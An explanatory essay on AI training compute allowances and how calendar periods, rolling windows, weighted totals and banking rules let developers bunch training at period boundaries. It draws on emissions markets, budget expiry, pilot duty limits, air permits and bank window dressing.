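# Preventing end-of-period surges under AI training compute allowances: rolling windows, multi-year periods, expiry, discounts and bank limits

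## Training allowances, accounting periods and why use bunches at their edges

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats "compute" alone as an umbrella term whose meaning depends on context.) More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so people who want AI to advance more slowly often propose limits on training compute.

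A regulator can ration training compute by giving each developer a number of allowances, each good for one unit of compute. The developer hands one back for every unit it uses. Emissions markets work the same way, with each allowance covering a ton of emissions. The regulator also has to choose a compliance period, the span of time over which it adds up the developer's use and compares the total with the allowances the developer holds. A year is the obvious choice, but the period could be shorter or longer.

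The regulator must then decide how freely developers can move allowances between periods. It can permit banking, borrowing, both or neither. Banking lets a developer keep unused allowances for a later period, and the stock it keeps is called its bank. A developer that borrows uses compute now against allowances that the regulator will issue later.

Under most of these choices, old allowances lapse or a new batch arrives at the end of a period, which gives the developer a reason to crowd its training just before or just after that date (boundary bunching). A developer can stay within its annual total and still do all of the year's training in one quarter. No allowance scheme for AI training appears to be in force, so evidence on how to prevent such surges has to come from emissions markets, public budgets, bank regulation, work-hour limits and network engineering.

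### Limiting growth instead of level

A limit on training compute can be a fixed ceiling or one that rises at a fixed rate. In 2023 Cleo Nardo argued for a rising ceiling, under which humanity would hold the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOM a year is about 58% annual growth (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), which means doubling roughly every 18 months and growing a hundredfold in a decade. Nardo took the number from the researcher Jaime Sevilla and the idea of a single shared target from the 2°C goal in climate policy, which people could support while disagreeing about policies and reasons.

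Nardo put the largest training runs of 2022 at about 10^24 operations and drew the line from there. The ceiling C for any model in year Y is then

log₁₀ C(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022),

which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations for 2026 and 4.0 × 10^25 for 2030. Actual growth at the time was about 0.5 OOM a year, two and a half times as fast. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eighteen times the ceiling for 2023. Under the target it would have had to wait until March 2029.

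The proposal is now out of date, but it already contained a timing problem of the kind that allowance schemes face. Nardo deliberately started the line at 1 January 2022, because if it had started on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have gained by stalling the talks. The ceiling also applied to each model separately, so a developer with enough chips could have trained ten models at the ceiling in the same month. To slow a developer's training as a whole, a rule has to add up the developer's compute use over a set period.

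Others have since argued for a rate that a regulator can adjust. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay of June 2026, favors caps that rise over time at a variable rate, on the ground that nobody can tell in advance when the critical window for safety will come. (Whether a rising cap should climb smoothly or in yearly steps is a separate matter.)

### The pacing debate in late 2026

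By the autumn of 2026 leading developers were themselves calling for limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow its capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This aim has become known as "pacing", which Amodei explicitly said does not mean halting training.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short fragment of text, and a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He expects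 new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. He did not set a first limit or a date for one, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted.

The measure has known defects. One that Pachocki himself lists, as reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, added that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it probably is. In a comment under the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that limiting how capable a trained model may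 be is a poor way to pace development, because developers keep accumulating algorithmic progress under the limit. He would rather cap compute or, as his second choice, impose deployment lags, which make developers wait before they use new models for AI research. If he is right, a capability limit lets developers build up something very like a banked allowance that no regulator tracks.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law based on five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. The limit would be a waiting period before a new frontier model could be used to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law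 to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, and to exempt safety work.

Amodei's fifth principle is pacing itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the law could either cap the computing power that companies devote to expanding capabilities, or block the training and deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei favors the thresholds but leaves their values to a qualified agency, and Diario TI notes that his essay gives no specific values.

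Neither man's preferred limits require a compliance period, because none of them adds up use. Perplexity limits and capability thresholds apply to a model, and the waiting period counts days from the end of a training run. Only caps on compute raise the question of a period. UA.News describes the cap that Amodei passed over but doesn't mention a period. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research and having companies disclose their use "regularly". A share also has to be measured over a period, such as a week, quarter or year. The question matters in practice because ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on inputs and methods, such as limits on compute, as the most representative case for pacing so far.

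### Three ways to bunch

Suppose a developer receives 12 units of allowance every 1 January and cannot buy or sell allowances. A unit can stand for any fixed amount of computing. The developer's hardware can use at most 4 units a month, so a 12-unit training run at full speed takes three months. In a full year the hardware could use 48 units, four times the annual allowance. Real developers add chips and run several projects at once, but this example holds the hardware and annual allowance constant so that any difference in what the developer can do comes from the accounting rule.

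The spare hardware makes bunching possible. If the chips could supply only 1 unit a month, rules about dates would make little difference.

If unused allowances lapse on 31 December and the developer reaches the end of October with 8 units left, it can either run its hardware at full capacity for two months or lose them. Because those allowances will be worth nothing in January, even a training run of doubtful value looks better than none. The same rule penalises developers that delay training for safety reasons. Anthropic has just postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen safeguards. Under a calendar-year allowance that lapsed in December, the company would have lost any allowances it had set aside for work in the old year.

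Bunching can also happen when no allowances would otherwise go unused. A developer that wants to train one very large model can save its 12 allowances for the year until October, use them all by the end of December, and then use the next year's 12 from January to March. This lets it use 24 units in one continuous six-month run while staying within both annual limits. The drawback is that the developer is idle for nine months before the run and nine months after it.

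With unlimited banking, the developer can save two years' allowances and add the third year's, giving it 36 units, enough for nine months at full speed. This surge need not happen near a period boundary. But if the developer starts in April of the third year, the fourth year's 12 units arrive just as the bank runs out, and the run can continue until the end of March.

These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Banking removes the reason for a December rush because unused allowances keep their value, but the allowances the developer no longer uses in December then accumulate for the nine-month surge.

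### Why a surge matters when the aim is time

An emissions regulator can be fairly relaxed about timing, because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm in December as in January. But a regulator who wants to give safety work time has to care when compute is used. Amodei's case for slowing down rests on gaining a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", and a surge in training brings that moment closer even if total compute stays the same in the long run.

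At Nardo's target of 0.2 OOM a year, the ceiling takes 18 months to double, the increase from a 12-unit run to a 24-unit run. Tripling, to a 36-unit run, takes almost two and a half years. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so three times the compute yields much less than three times the progress. But a limit on growth would spread this increase in compute over years, while a developer with a large enough bank can make it in one run.

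A reasonable objection is that a surge uses up allowances, so a lull must come before or after it, and safety researchers can work through the lull. If the lull comes afterwards, they can also study the newest model, which has some value. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

How much a lull after a surge helps depends on where the danger lies. If the main risk comes with public release, a developer can surge, stop, test the model and hold it back for as long as the tests require. If the risk comes with the model's existence or its use inside the company, the lull starts after the risk has begun. The finished model can already be helping to design the next one, which is the process that Amodei's waiting period would slow. Research can also continue during a lull in large training runs. UA.News reports that Anthropic's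 smaller-scale research continues during its delay, which offsets part of the time gained. And if nobody can predict when the critical window will open, the surge could fall within it. The objection shows that a surge followed by a lull is better than no limit, but it is still much worse than steady use.

### The surge bound

Comparing rules requires a measure that does not depend on calendar dates. The surge bound of a rule, B(L), is the most compute that the rule permits in any interval of length L, whenever it starts. Network engineers use the same kind of function, called an arrival curve, to limit the data that a sender may put into a network. An annual account checks only the twelve months that begin on 1 January. The surge bound also covers the six months that begin on 1 October, when the developer's back-to-back run gives B(6) = 24, with L in months.

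A limit on use over short intervals also limits use over long ones. Any interval can be cut in two, so B(L₁ + L₂) can never exceed B(L₁) + B(L₂), and a rule that limits use to 1 unit in every month also limits it to 12 units in every year. The reverse isn't true, because a rule that limits use to 12 units in every twelve-month stretch still lets the developer use all 12 in three months.

With no rule, only the hardware limits the developer in the example, so B(L) = 4L. Under ideal pacing, the developer uses 1 unit a month, so B(L) = L.

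| Length of interval | Most compute with no rule (units) | Ideal case (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 1 |
| 3 months | 12 | 3 |
| 6 months | 24 | 6 |
| 12 months | 48 | 12 |

In the ideal case, the developer gains nothing by hurrying or delaying its training. But a 12-unit run that the hardware could finish in three months takes twelve, and three quarters of the chips must stand idle or do something other than training throughout that time.

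## Fixed calendar periods

The simplest way to enforce an annual allowance is with a counter that starts at zero on 1 January and rises with every unit of compute the developer uses. When it reaches 12, the developer has to stop training until the counter resets the next 1 January. Unused allowances lapse, and the developer can't borrow from the year ahead.

This reset allows the back-to-back run from October to March. The counter reaches 12 on the night of 31 December and returns to zero, so training continues without a break. The developer uses 24 units in six months, four times the intended pace. The annual limit doesn't slow the run, because the hardware could not have done more even without it.

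### How much fits around one boundary

The same thing happens with any allowance and any period. Let A be the allowance for one period. Any stretch of time no longer than one period touches at most two periods, and the developer can use at most A in each, so the total is at most 2A. To reach 2A, a developer whose hardware can use h units a month needs A/h months on each side of the boundary to use a full allowance, or three months in the example.

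The excess does not grow over longer stretches. A stretch as long as n periods touches at most n + 1 of them, so the developer can use at most (n + 1)A. With 12 units a year, the developer can use up to 24 units in some twelve-month stretch and up to 132 in some ten-year stretch, compared with intended totals of 12 and 120. An annual counter therefore works quite well for limiting use over a decade but very badly for limiting use over a few months.

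The rule determines how much compute the developer can use in a surge, but with more chips it could use that compute faster. If it tripled its chips, it could use the same 24 units in two months instead of six. Each new data center would shorten the surge, even if the regulator never raised the allowance.

Software engineers know this flaw from rate limiters, programs that cap how many requests each user may send to an online service. The simplest design is the fixed window, which counts requests within a set period, such as a minute, and then starts again from zero. In antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a user with a limit of 100 requests a minute sends 100 at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:01, making 200 requests in two seconds without exceeding the limit in either minute. According to Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*, changing the window's length doesn't prevent this doubling,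 and a quota of 10 requests an hour has the same weakness.

Arcjet, which sells rate-limiting software, considers a fixed window suitable where a burst of twice the quota can't overload the system it protects. It advises against fixed windows on login pages, where an attacker could guess twice as many passwords as the quota appears to allow. A regulator can apply the same test to training. If it can accept 24 units within twelve months, it can set an annual allowance of 12. If it can accept only 12, it could cut the annual allowance to 6, so that two allowances used back to back come to 12. But a developer that trains steadily would then get half a unit a month, although the regulator considers one unit a month safe.

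Developers' surges can also coincide if their allowances reset on the same date. Arcjet notes that online services can see load spikes when many users retry at the same reset time. If four developers like the one in the example all have allowances that reset on 1 January, they can use 96 units between October and March. The regulator could instead start their years on 1 January, 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, which would limit the four together to 60 units in any six months. Each could still use 24, however, and a surge by a single frontier developer may be enough to lead to a dangerous model sooner. The regulator would also have to stop companies with a common owner from passing work to whichever one had just received its allowances.

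### Do people really rush?

Evidence on what people actually do with allowances that lapse comes mainly from public budgets, because many government agencies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) tested whether this makes agencies rush to spend, using data on US federal procurement in the fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Spending in the last week of the fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Nearly 9% of a year's spending fell in that week, compared with just under 2% if spending had been even.

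A spike like this doesn't prove waste, since an agency may sensibly hold money back for an emergency and spend it on something useful if none comes. So Liebman and Mahoney also compared the official quality ratings of large information technology (IT) projects. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, as one would expect if agencies fund projects in September that they would have turned down in March. A developer with 8 units left in November has the same reason to start a training run of doubtful value.

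The Justice Department had special authority to roll over unused money and spend it on IT later, and its IT spending showed only a small spike at the end of the year. This supports the view that much of the year-end rush happens because unused money expires.

The comparison covers only one department with rollover authority. It was not chosen at random, and it may have managed its projects better than other agencies or bought different things. The evidence on quality is even weaker because it comes from a single contract. An earlier draft of the paper reported a well-above-average rating for the department's only major IT contract from late in the year. The comparison also can't show whether rollover is safe when large reserves are themselves the danger. A department that saves for two years and then buys a big computer system all at once does no particular harm, but a developer that saves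 allowances for two years can train a much larger model.

Training also differs from procurement in ways that could make surges smaller or larger. An agency's money counts as spent when it signs a contract, although the work may take years, so the September spike is a spike in commitments. A developer's compute counts only as its chips run, and in the example they can't exceed four times the average pace. If the regulator instead counted a whole run on the day the developer registered it, registrations could bunch as sharply as contracts do. The procurement data show only the rush before a boundary, while the 24-unit run also needs a rush after it. But a developer that wants one very large model has a strong reason to combine two years' allowances, even if few agencies have a reason to combine two years' budgets.

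### When the rush is only paperwork

Some rushes at a deadline involve no change in the regulated activity, and China's national carbon market has had some of the sharpest of these. According to *China National ETS*, a factsheet from the International Carbon Action Partnership, companies report each year's emissions by the end of the following March, the authorities verify the reports, and the companies then surrender their allowances. In December 2024, companies were surrendering allowances for 2023. Any company that bought allowances that month was paying for emissions that were at least eleven months old and that it could no longer change.

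Trading was very uneven. Companies traded 149.4 million tons of allowances in the last quarter of 2024 (Caixin Global, 2025), 79% of the year's 188.65 million tons (Liu, *China's Carbon Market System*, 2025). They traded 40.20 million tons in the five trading days from 9 to 13 December alone, according to Sxcoal's *Weekly* market review. After the deadline, trading fell to 6.46 million tons for the whole first quarter of 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025), less than a sixth of the total for that December week. On 14 January the market had its first day without a trade since it opened in 2021, which Mysteel's *China Carbon Market Sees First Zero Trade on Buyer-Seller Standoff* (2025) attributes to frequent policy changes as well as the lull after the deadline.

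Trading was again concentrated late in the year in 2025. Liu's figures show 50.29 million tons traded in the first seven months, and Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026) gives 235 million for the full year. The last five months therefore accounted for almost four fifths of the trade.

China's first two compliance periods lasted two years each, so there was no regular surrender deadline at the end of 2022. Trade that year was 50.86 million tons (Wang, Li and Li, 2023), compared with about 212 million in 2023, when a deadline returned. This suggests that deadlines increase trade, but trade also picked up in November and December 2022, so they can't explain the whole seasonal pattern.

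Officials can also change when this kind of rush happens. In 2021 the environment ministry wanted 95% of companies to comply by 15 December and the rest by 31 December. Daily trading reached a record 14.88 million tons on 14 December, S&P Global (2021) reported, and a new record of 20.48 million two days later. For the next deadline, at the end of 2023, the ministry published its instructions in July and local authorities had companies plan their trading early. The busiest month then moved from December to October, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)* (2024).

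These figures don't measure whether power plants emit more near the end of a calendar year, and China would be a poor place to look for this effect. A Chinese plant that generates more electricity also receives more allowances, and in the first three compliance periods companies could bank unlimited leftover allowances. The trading rush therefore happened even though the total was not fixed and leftover allowances were not about to expire. Companies that were short of allowances seem mostly to have put off buying them until they had to.

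If a regulator let AI developers trade allowances, it should expect trading to crowd before the surrender date in the same way, and shouldn't mistake this for a surge in training. To track training, it would need compute-use figures at least monthly. China already collects monthly emissions figures, which companies have 40 days after each month to report. Still, *Policy Impacts and Price Fluctuation Characteristics of China's National Emissions Trading System*, a 2025 paper, lists crowded trading among the factors behind abrupt shifts in the Chinese allowance price, and such shifts make it harder for companies to plan.

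### The case for the calendar

Fixed periods are easy to administer, despite the surge at the boundary. The regulator needs only one running total for each developer, and an auditor can check the year from two meter readings, one on the first day and one on the last. Neither has to establish in which week a particular run took place. Fixed windows simplify rate limiters in the same way, because they require only a single count for each user, while an exact sliding window requires storing the time of every recent request.

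A developer also knows on 1 January that it has 12 units for the year, however much compute it used the year before, and can plan its runs and chip purchases around that number. Companies already close their accounts once a year, so the same auditors could check compute and money together. Any dispute over a breach is about whether the year's total is above 12 units.

Annual accounts have worked for more than two thousand companies at once in China, which switched from two-year to one-year periods in 2023. According to ICAP, 99.98% of the companies covered surrendered their allowances for that year. This is weak evidence that annual accounts make compliance easy, because the companies received most of their allowances free and the rules limited how large a shortfall they could face.

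The Chinese timetable would be much too slow for training, however. A developer that broke its limit in February 2027 might not have to settle until the end of 2028. An emitter whose shortfall is discovered late can still make up for it by buying allowances, and in China it also faces a fine of five to ten times the shortfall's market value, but no fine can undo a training run. The counter for training therefore has to work like a rate limiter, which rejects any request that would exceed the quota. This requires a meter that the regulator can read while a run is under way. The meter makes fixed periods somewhat less simple, though a rule that also depends on the date of every past run would add much more complexity.

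### Shorter periods

The regulator could keep the annual total of 12 units and hand it out in smaller parts, for instance 3 units a quarter or 1 a month. The same derivation applies, so the most that the developer can fit around one boundary falls from 24 units to 6 or 2. The surge bounds show how quickly the problem shrinks:

| Length of interval | No rule (units) | 12 a year | 3 a quarter | 1 a month | Ideal case |
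|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 months | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 months | 24 | 24 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 12 months | 48 | 24 | 15 | 13 | 12 |

Under quarterly periods, the developer can still run at full capacity for a month, but it can't sustain that for long. Under monthly periods, it can never get more than 1 unit ahead of the ideal case over any of these intervals.

The drawback of shorter periods is that long runs take much longer. With an annual counter, a 12-unit run can still finish in three months. With 3 units a quarter, the run needs the allowances of four quarters. On the fastest schedule, the developer uses 3 units in about the last three weeks of one quarter, 3 in each of the next two quarters and 3 in about the first three weeks of the fourth, so the run takes seven and a half months. With 1 unit a month, it takes ten and a half months.

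The developer doesn't lose its work when the allowances run out, because it can save the model's state and continue later. But it has to commit for most of a year to a design that may be out of date before the run ends. The regulator may have set the limit to slow such runs.

Losing allowance because of an interruption is harder to justify as a consequence of pacing. Suppose a developer trains at 1 unit a month and stops for all of May to investigate a safety problem. Under monthly periods, it permanently loses May's allowance. Under an annual allowance, it can catch up with about a week of extra training at full speed at any time before the end of December. With monthly periods, a delay as long as Anthropic's can make a developer lose an allowance at any time of year, not only over the new year. The developer has to weigh that loss when it decides whether to stop.

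Shorter periods also create more dates on which unused allowances expire. Before each date, the developer has a small reason to run something of little value, although it can now lose at most 1 unit instead of 12.

However short the period is, a developer can still use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it. The regulator can only eliminate this doubling by removing the reset, as engineers do when they replace a fixed window with a sliding one.

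## Rolling windows and running averages

Under a rolling window, nothing resets. Every day the regulator checks how much compute the developer has used over the last W months, and this total may never exceed the allowance A:

U(t − W, t) ≤ A at every time t,

where U(a, b) is the compute used between times a and b. The difference between A and the current total is the developer's room, the amount it could use at once without breaking the limit.

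Suppose the limit is 12 units in any 12 months. A developer that trains at full speed from October to December uses all 12 units. Its total is still 12 on 1 January, because all of that training took place within the past year, and it can't resume until October. The 24-unit run across New Year, which took six months under the calendar account, now takes fifteen, because the developer must wait nine months between two three-month periods of training. But a 12-unit run still takes only three months, so the rule doesn't slow a developer that wants only one such run a year.

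A shorter window does. If the limit is 3 units in any 3 months, the developer can use 3 units in about three weeks, but must start each burst at least three months after the previous one began. A 12-unit run takes four bursts and finishes after nine and three quarter months, compared with seven and a half months under a limit of 3 units per calendar quarter.

For an interval of any length, write L = nW + r, where n is the number of whole windows that fit into L and r is what remains. If the hardware can use h units a month and could exceed A within one window, the surge bound is

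B(L) = nA + min(h × r, A).

Over any interval that lasts a whole number of windows, the developer therefore cannot use more than the intended total. Under a calendar account, it could always gain one extra allowance, however many years the interval covered.

### The anniversary effect

Once a developer's total has reached the limit, it can use new compute only as fast as old use drops out of the window. If u(t) is its rate of use at time t, then

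u(t) ≤ u(t − W) whenever the window is full.

Under a rolling 12-month window, a developer regains room at the same rate it used it a year earlier. One that used 12 units from January to March, at 4 units a month, gets back 4 units a month from the following January. It can repeat the burst every year because the rule never forces it to spread its use more evenly.

The repeated bursts stay a year apart, so they can't join into one long run as they could around a calendar boundary. Each developer has its own anniversary, so different developers' bursts don't have to coincide. They may well coincide if the scheme starts with every window empty, because every developer would then have 12 units of room on the same day, and those that rushed could rush again on that date each year.

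Developers no longer have a reason to rush in December, because room doesn't lapse on a set date. A developer with 8 units of room at the end of October still has at least 8 in January if it waits. Anthropic would not have lost any allowance to the change of year by postponing from November to January. Waiting does still reduce use slightly. A developer that does one 12-unit burst a year and starts a month late must also start the next one a month late, so it loses about one unit of use in the long run.

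A gap in training also recurs a year later. Suppose a developer trains at 1 unit a month, stops for all of May to investigate a safety problem and catches up by using 2 units in June. Its window is then full again. The following May, no old use drops out of the window, so the developer has to stop for the whole month. It can avoid this only by leaving 1 unit unused in the meantime, in which case it never catches up. A rolling window treats a safety pause better than monthly periods do, but a regulator that wanted to encourage such pauses might still have to make an exception for them.

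### Several windows at once

One way to tame the anniversary burst is to apply several windows together:

U(t − Wᵢ, t) ≤ Aᵢ for every window i and every time t.

The surge bound is then at most the lowest bound that any of the windows would give alone. The limits for shorter windows must be higher than a proportional share of the yearly limit, or the yearly limit becomes redundant.

The regulator could instead allow 2 units in any month, 4 in any 3 months and 12 in any 12 months. On the fastest schedule, the developer uses 2 units in half a month, waits half a month, uses 2 more, and then waits until three months after it started to repeat the cycle. It finishes a 12-unit run in seven and a half months and has to idle for four and a half of them. The developer can still start using compute again at the anniversary, but it can no longer use 12 units in the following three months.

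Software engineers combine limits in this way too. antirez gives the example of a program that allows 10 requests a second, 100 a minute and 1,000 an hour, and rejects any request that would exceed one of these limits. A user who sent 10 requests every second would reach the per-minute limit after ten seconds.

### Weighted averages

A rolling window counts a unit in full for twelve months and then not at all. An exponentially weighted total counts it a little less each day, so no date exists on which a whole burst drops out. The total S at time t is

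S(t) = ∫ u(s) e^(−(t − s)/τ) ds, taken over all past times s,

where τ is a time constant that determines how quickly past use fades. The regulator doesn't need to keep the full history, because it can multiply yesterday's total by a fixed factor just below one and add today's use. A developer that steadily uses R units a month has a total of Rτ, so the limit S ≤ Rτ permits that pace and no faster one in the long run.

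With τ = 3 months and R = 1 unit a month, the limit is 3. A developer that has been idle for a long time can train at full speed for about 26 days, using 3.45 units, and then continue at 1 unit a month indefinitely. It finishes a 12-unit run in 9.4 months. If it stops after the initial burst, its total falls by 28% in one month and by 63% in three, so it gradually regains room under the limit.

The surge bound consists of a steady rate plus a fixed extra amount:

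B(L) = min(hL, RL + (h − R) τ ln(h / (h − R))).

However many chips the developer adds, the extra amount can never exceed Rτ, or 3 units in the example. (A token bucket, another rate limiter, gives a curve of the same shape.)

The drawback is that a developer can use more than its annual allowance after a long rest. With τ = 3, it could use 14.6 units in twelve months. A time constant of 12 months is looser than a yearly window. It would let a rested developer use 13.8 units in three and a half months and 22.4 in a year, almost as many as under the calendar account. A regulator that chose a weighted total would need a short time constant, and also a yearly window if the annual total mattered.

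| | 12 per calendar year | 12 in any 12 months | 3 in any 3 months | 2, 4 and 12 in any 1, 3 and 12 months | Weighted total, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most compute in 1 month (units) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| In 3 months | 12 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5.6 |
| In 6 months | 24 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| In 12 months | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14.6 |
| Fastest 12-unit run (months) | 3 | 3 | 9.75 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
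| Fastest 24-unit run (months) | 6 | 15 | 21.75 | 19.5 | 21.4 |

Engineers also use a cheaper weighting that a regulator of training should avoid. The sliding window counter keeps only two numbers, the count for the current fixed window and the count for the previous one, and estimates the rolling total as

current count + previous count × share of the previous window still within reach.

Upstash's *Ratelimiting Algorithms* gives an example with a limit of 10 requests a minute. A user made 4 requests in the previous minute and has made 5 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. The estimate is 4 × 45/60 + 5 = 8, which is below the limit, so the program accepts the next request. Upstash warns that the formula assumes requests arrived evenly throughout the previous window.

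A developer that bunches its training violates that assumption. If it uses 12 units from October to December, the formula counts them as spread over the whole year and restores 1 unit of its allowance each month from January. By the end of September it can have used another 9, making 21 units in twelve months under a limit of 12. Online services accept such errors to save storage, but a regulator of training would need only 365 daily readings for each developer, so it has no reason to approximate.

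### Pilots and air permits

Rolling limits have replaced calendar limits in other fields, though not always to prevent bunching. For decades the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited airline pilots to 100 flight hours in 30 days and 1,000 in a calendar year. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) made both limits rolling for passenger flights from January 2014. According to eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*, pilots may now fly at most 100 hours in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) and 1,000 in any 365 consecutive days.

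The FAA wanted a standard that meant the same thing everywhere, because one airline's calendar day might start at midnight and another's at 9 a.m., and a month could have 28 to 31 days. Boeing and the airline Allegiant objected that carriers would have to change their scheduling systems and that pilots would find the annual limit harder to track. The FAA replied that modern scheduling programs and spreadsheets could handle both easily. One commenter, AMA, argued that calendar periods would invite abuse, but the FAA didn't give this as its reason.

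Under the old rule, the annual limit alone would in principle have let a pilot fly 2,000 hours in the twelve months around New Year. The monthly limit reduced this to about 1,200, so it had already prevented most of the possible excess before the FAA made the annual limit a rolling one.

The FAA considered dropping the annual limit of 1,000 hours and setting the monthly limit at 83, which is about one-twelfth of it. It kept both limits because it concluded that the change would needlessly prevent airlines from scheduling extra flights in busy months. It took the same approach to flight duty, which includes work before a flight as well as time in the air, with limits of 60 hours in any 168 hours (one week) and 190 in any 672 (four weeks), the latter an average of 47.5 a week.

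The critics questioned whether old work should count at all. Boeing said no scientific evidence showed that an event 672 hours ago predictably affects alertness now. A pilots' union doubted that someone who could safely fly 100 hours a month for ten months would become dangerously tired in the eleventh. The FAA's answer rested mainly on its experience that pilots flew safely within the existing limits. The agency had looked at European rules too, but it conceded that their goals might differ somewhat from its own. (A group of regional airlines had said the European limits were partly meant to share tiring work fairly.)

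The same doubt applies to training. A run that ended eleven months ago doesn't make today's run more dangerous the way earlier flights make a pilot more tired. The yearly window makes sense instead because it limits how fast the frontier moves over a year. A regulator worried mainly about sudden jumps should put more weight on the one- to three-month windows.

US air regulators had stronger objections to calendar years. New factories and power plants that could emit large amounts of pollution must pass a demanding review before construction, but they can avoid it by accepting a binding limit on how much they operate or produce. The Environmental Protection Agency's memo *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986) said the limit should generally cover no more than a month, because with an annual average the agency might have to wait a long time before it could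 act on a breach. Where a monthly limit would not work, the memo accepted a yearly total that rolled forward each day, so that the plant had to comply over "any consecutive 365 days".

Hunt and Seitz (1989) made the policy stricter in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*. They allowed calendar-year limits "under no circumstances" and reserved long rolling limits for plants whose production varied substantially and unpredictably, such as emergency boilers. The permit for a pulp drier that always shut down from December to April could instead set a limit of zero hours for those months and a suitable limit for each of the others.

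Rasnic (1992), in *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, went through nine kinds of business and explained that the burden of proof lay with the plant. A printer of Christmas cards could usually predict its busy season, so it would normally get higher monthly limits for that season instead of a rolling year. A developer that plans a large training run months ahead is in much the same position. Under this approach, it would have to apply for a higher limit in advance, and the regulator would know when to expect the run.

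Rasnic also addressed the first year, when a rolling total has no earlier data to include. He thought it reasonable for permits to set interim limits for that year. The Koch refinery was willing to count its emissions from the year before new heaters started up, and EPA noted that this would make the limit enforceable from the first day.

Either method could prevent a common burst at the start of a training scheme, but counting past use would be harsh. A developer that had run at full speed for the previous year would start with 48 units in its window and would have to stop training for nine months to bring the total down to 12. An interim limit of about 1 unit a month would let it continue while its history built up.

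American air regulation still uses twelve-month rolling totals. Plants with a permit that caps emissions for the whole site must monitor and report them this way, and EPA (2020) put the number of such permits issued since 2003 at about 70. EPA's index *Limiting Potential to Emit (PTE) & Synthetic Minor Sources*, updated in March 2026, still lists the older memos, though the agency cautions that a listed document may not reflect its current views. This record shows that agencies can run rolling limits and that annual calendar limits are hard to enforce in time, but not how much plants or airlines bunched their activity before or after the change.

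### What banks do on reporting day

Bank regulation provides better evidence on behavior. A bank's leverage ratio compares its capital with its total exposures, and regulators set a minimum. Euro area banks have reported the ratio as it stood on the last day of the quarter, whereas US banks report an average of daily values, according to a European Central Bank footnote quoted by the financial research firm Finadium. A bank that reports a single day can improve its ratio by reducing its exposures just before that day and increasing them again afterwards, which regulators call window dressing. A training surge is an increase in activity before the date rather than a reduction, but both happen because the date affects what counts.

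Repos are convenient for this. In a repo, a bank borrows cash for a short time, often overnight, against securities it promises to buy back. The cash adds to its exposures only until the contract ends.

Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, used confidential data on individual transactions to reconstruct the daily repo books of 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks cut their repo volumes before every period end in the sample, by about 12.5% (€66 billion) at quarter ends and by up to 25% (€132 billion) at year ends.

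Such dips could have other causes, such as lenders withdrawing from banks at the end of a quarter, so the researchers checked when each kind of contract declined. Two-week contracts began to fall ten to eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week contracts five to six days before and overnight contracts only in the last two days. Each decline began when new contracts of that length would still be on the books on the reporting date. Repo rates fell at the same time, which suggests that banks wanted to borrow less, since a shortage of lenders would have pushed rates up.

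Banks that stood to gain more also made larger cuts. Banks in the lower half of the range of leverage ratios cut €1.7 billion more at the end of a quarter than those in the upper half, and a further €2.3 billion at the end of a year. Bassi and colleagues found no such difference for banks with weaker risk-weighted capital ratios, which repo cash doesn't affect. Together with the timing, this is strong evidence that the reporting rule caused much of the dip.

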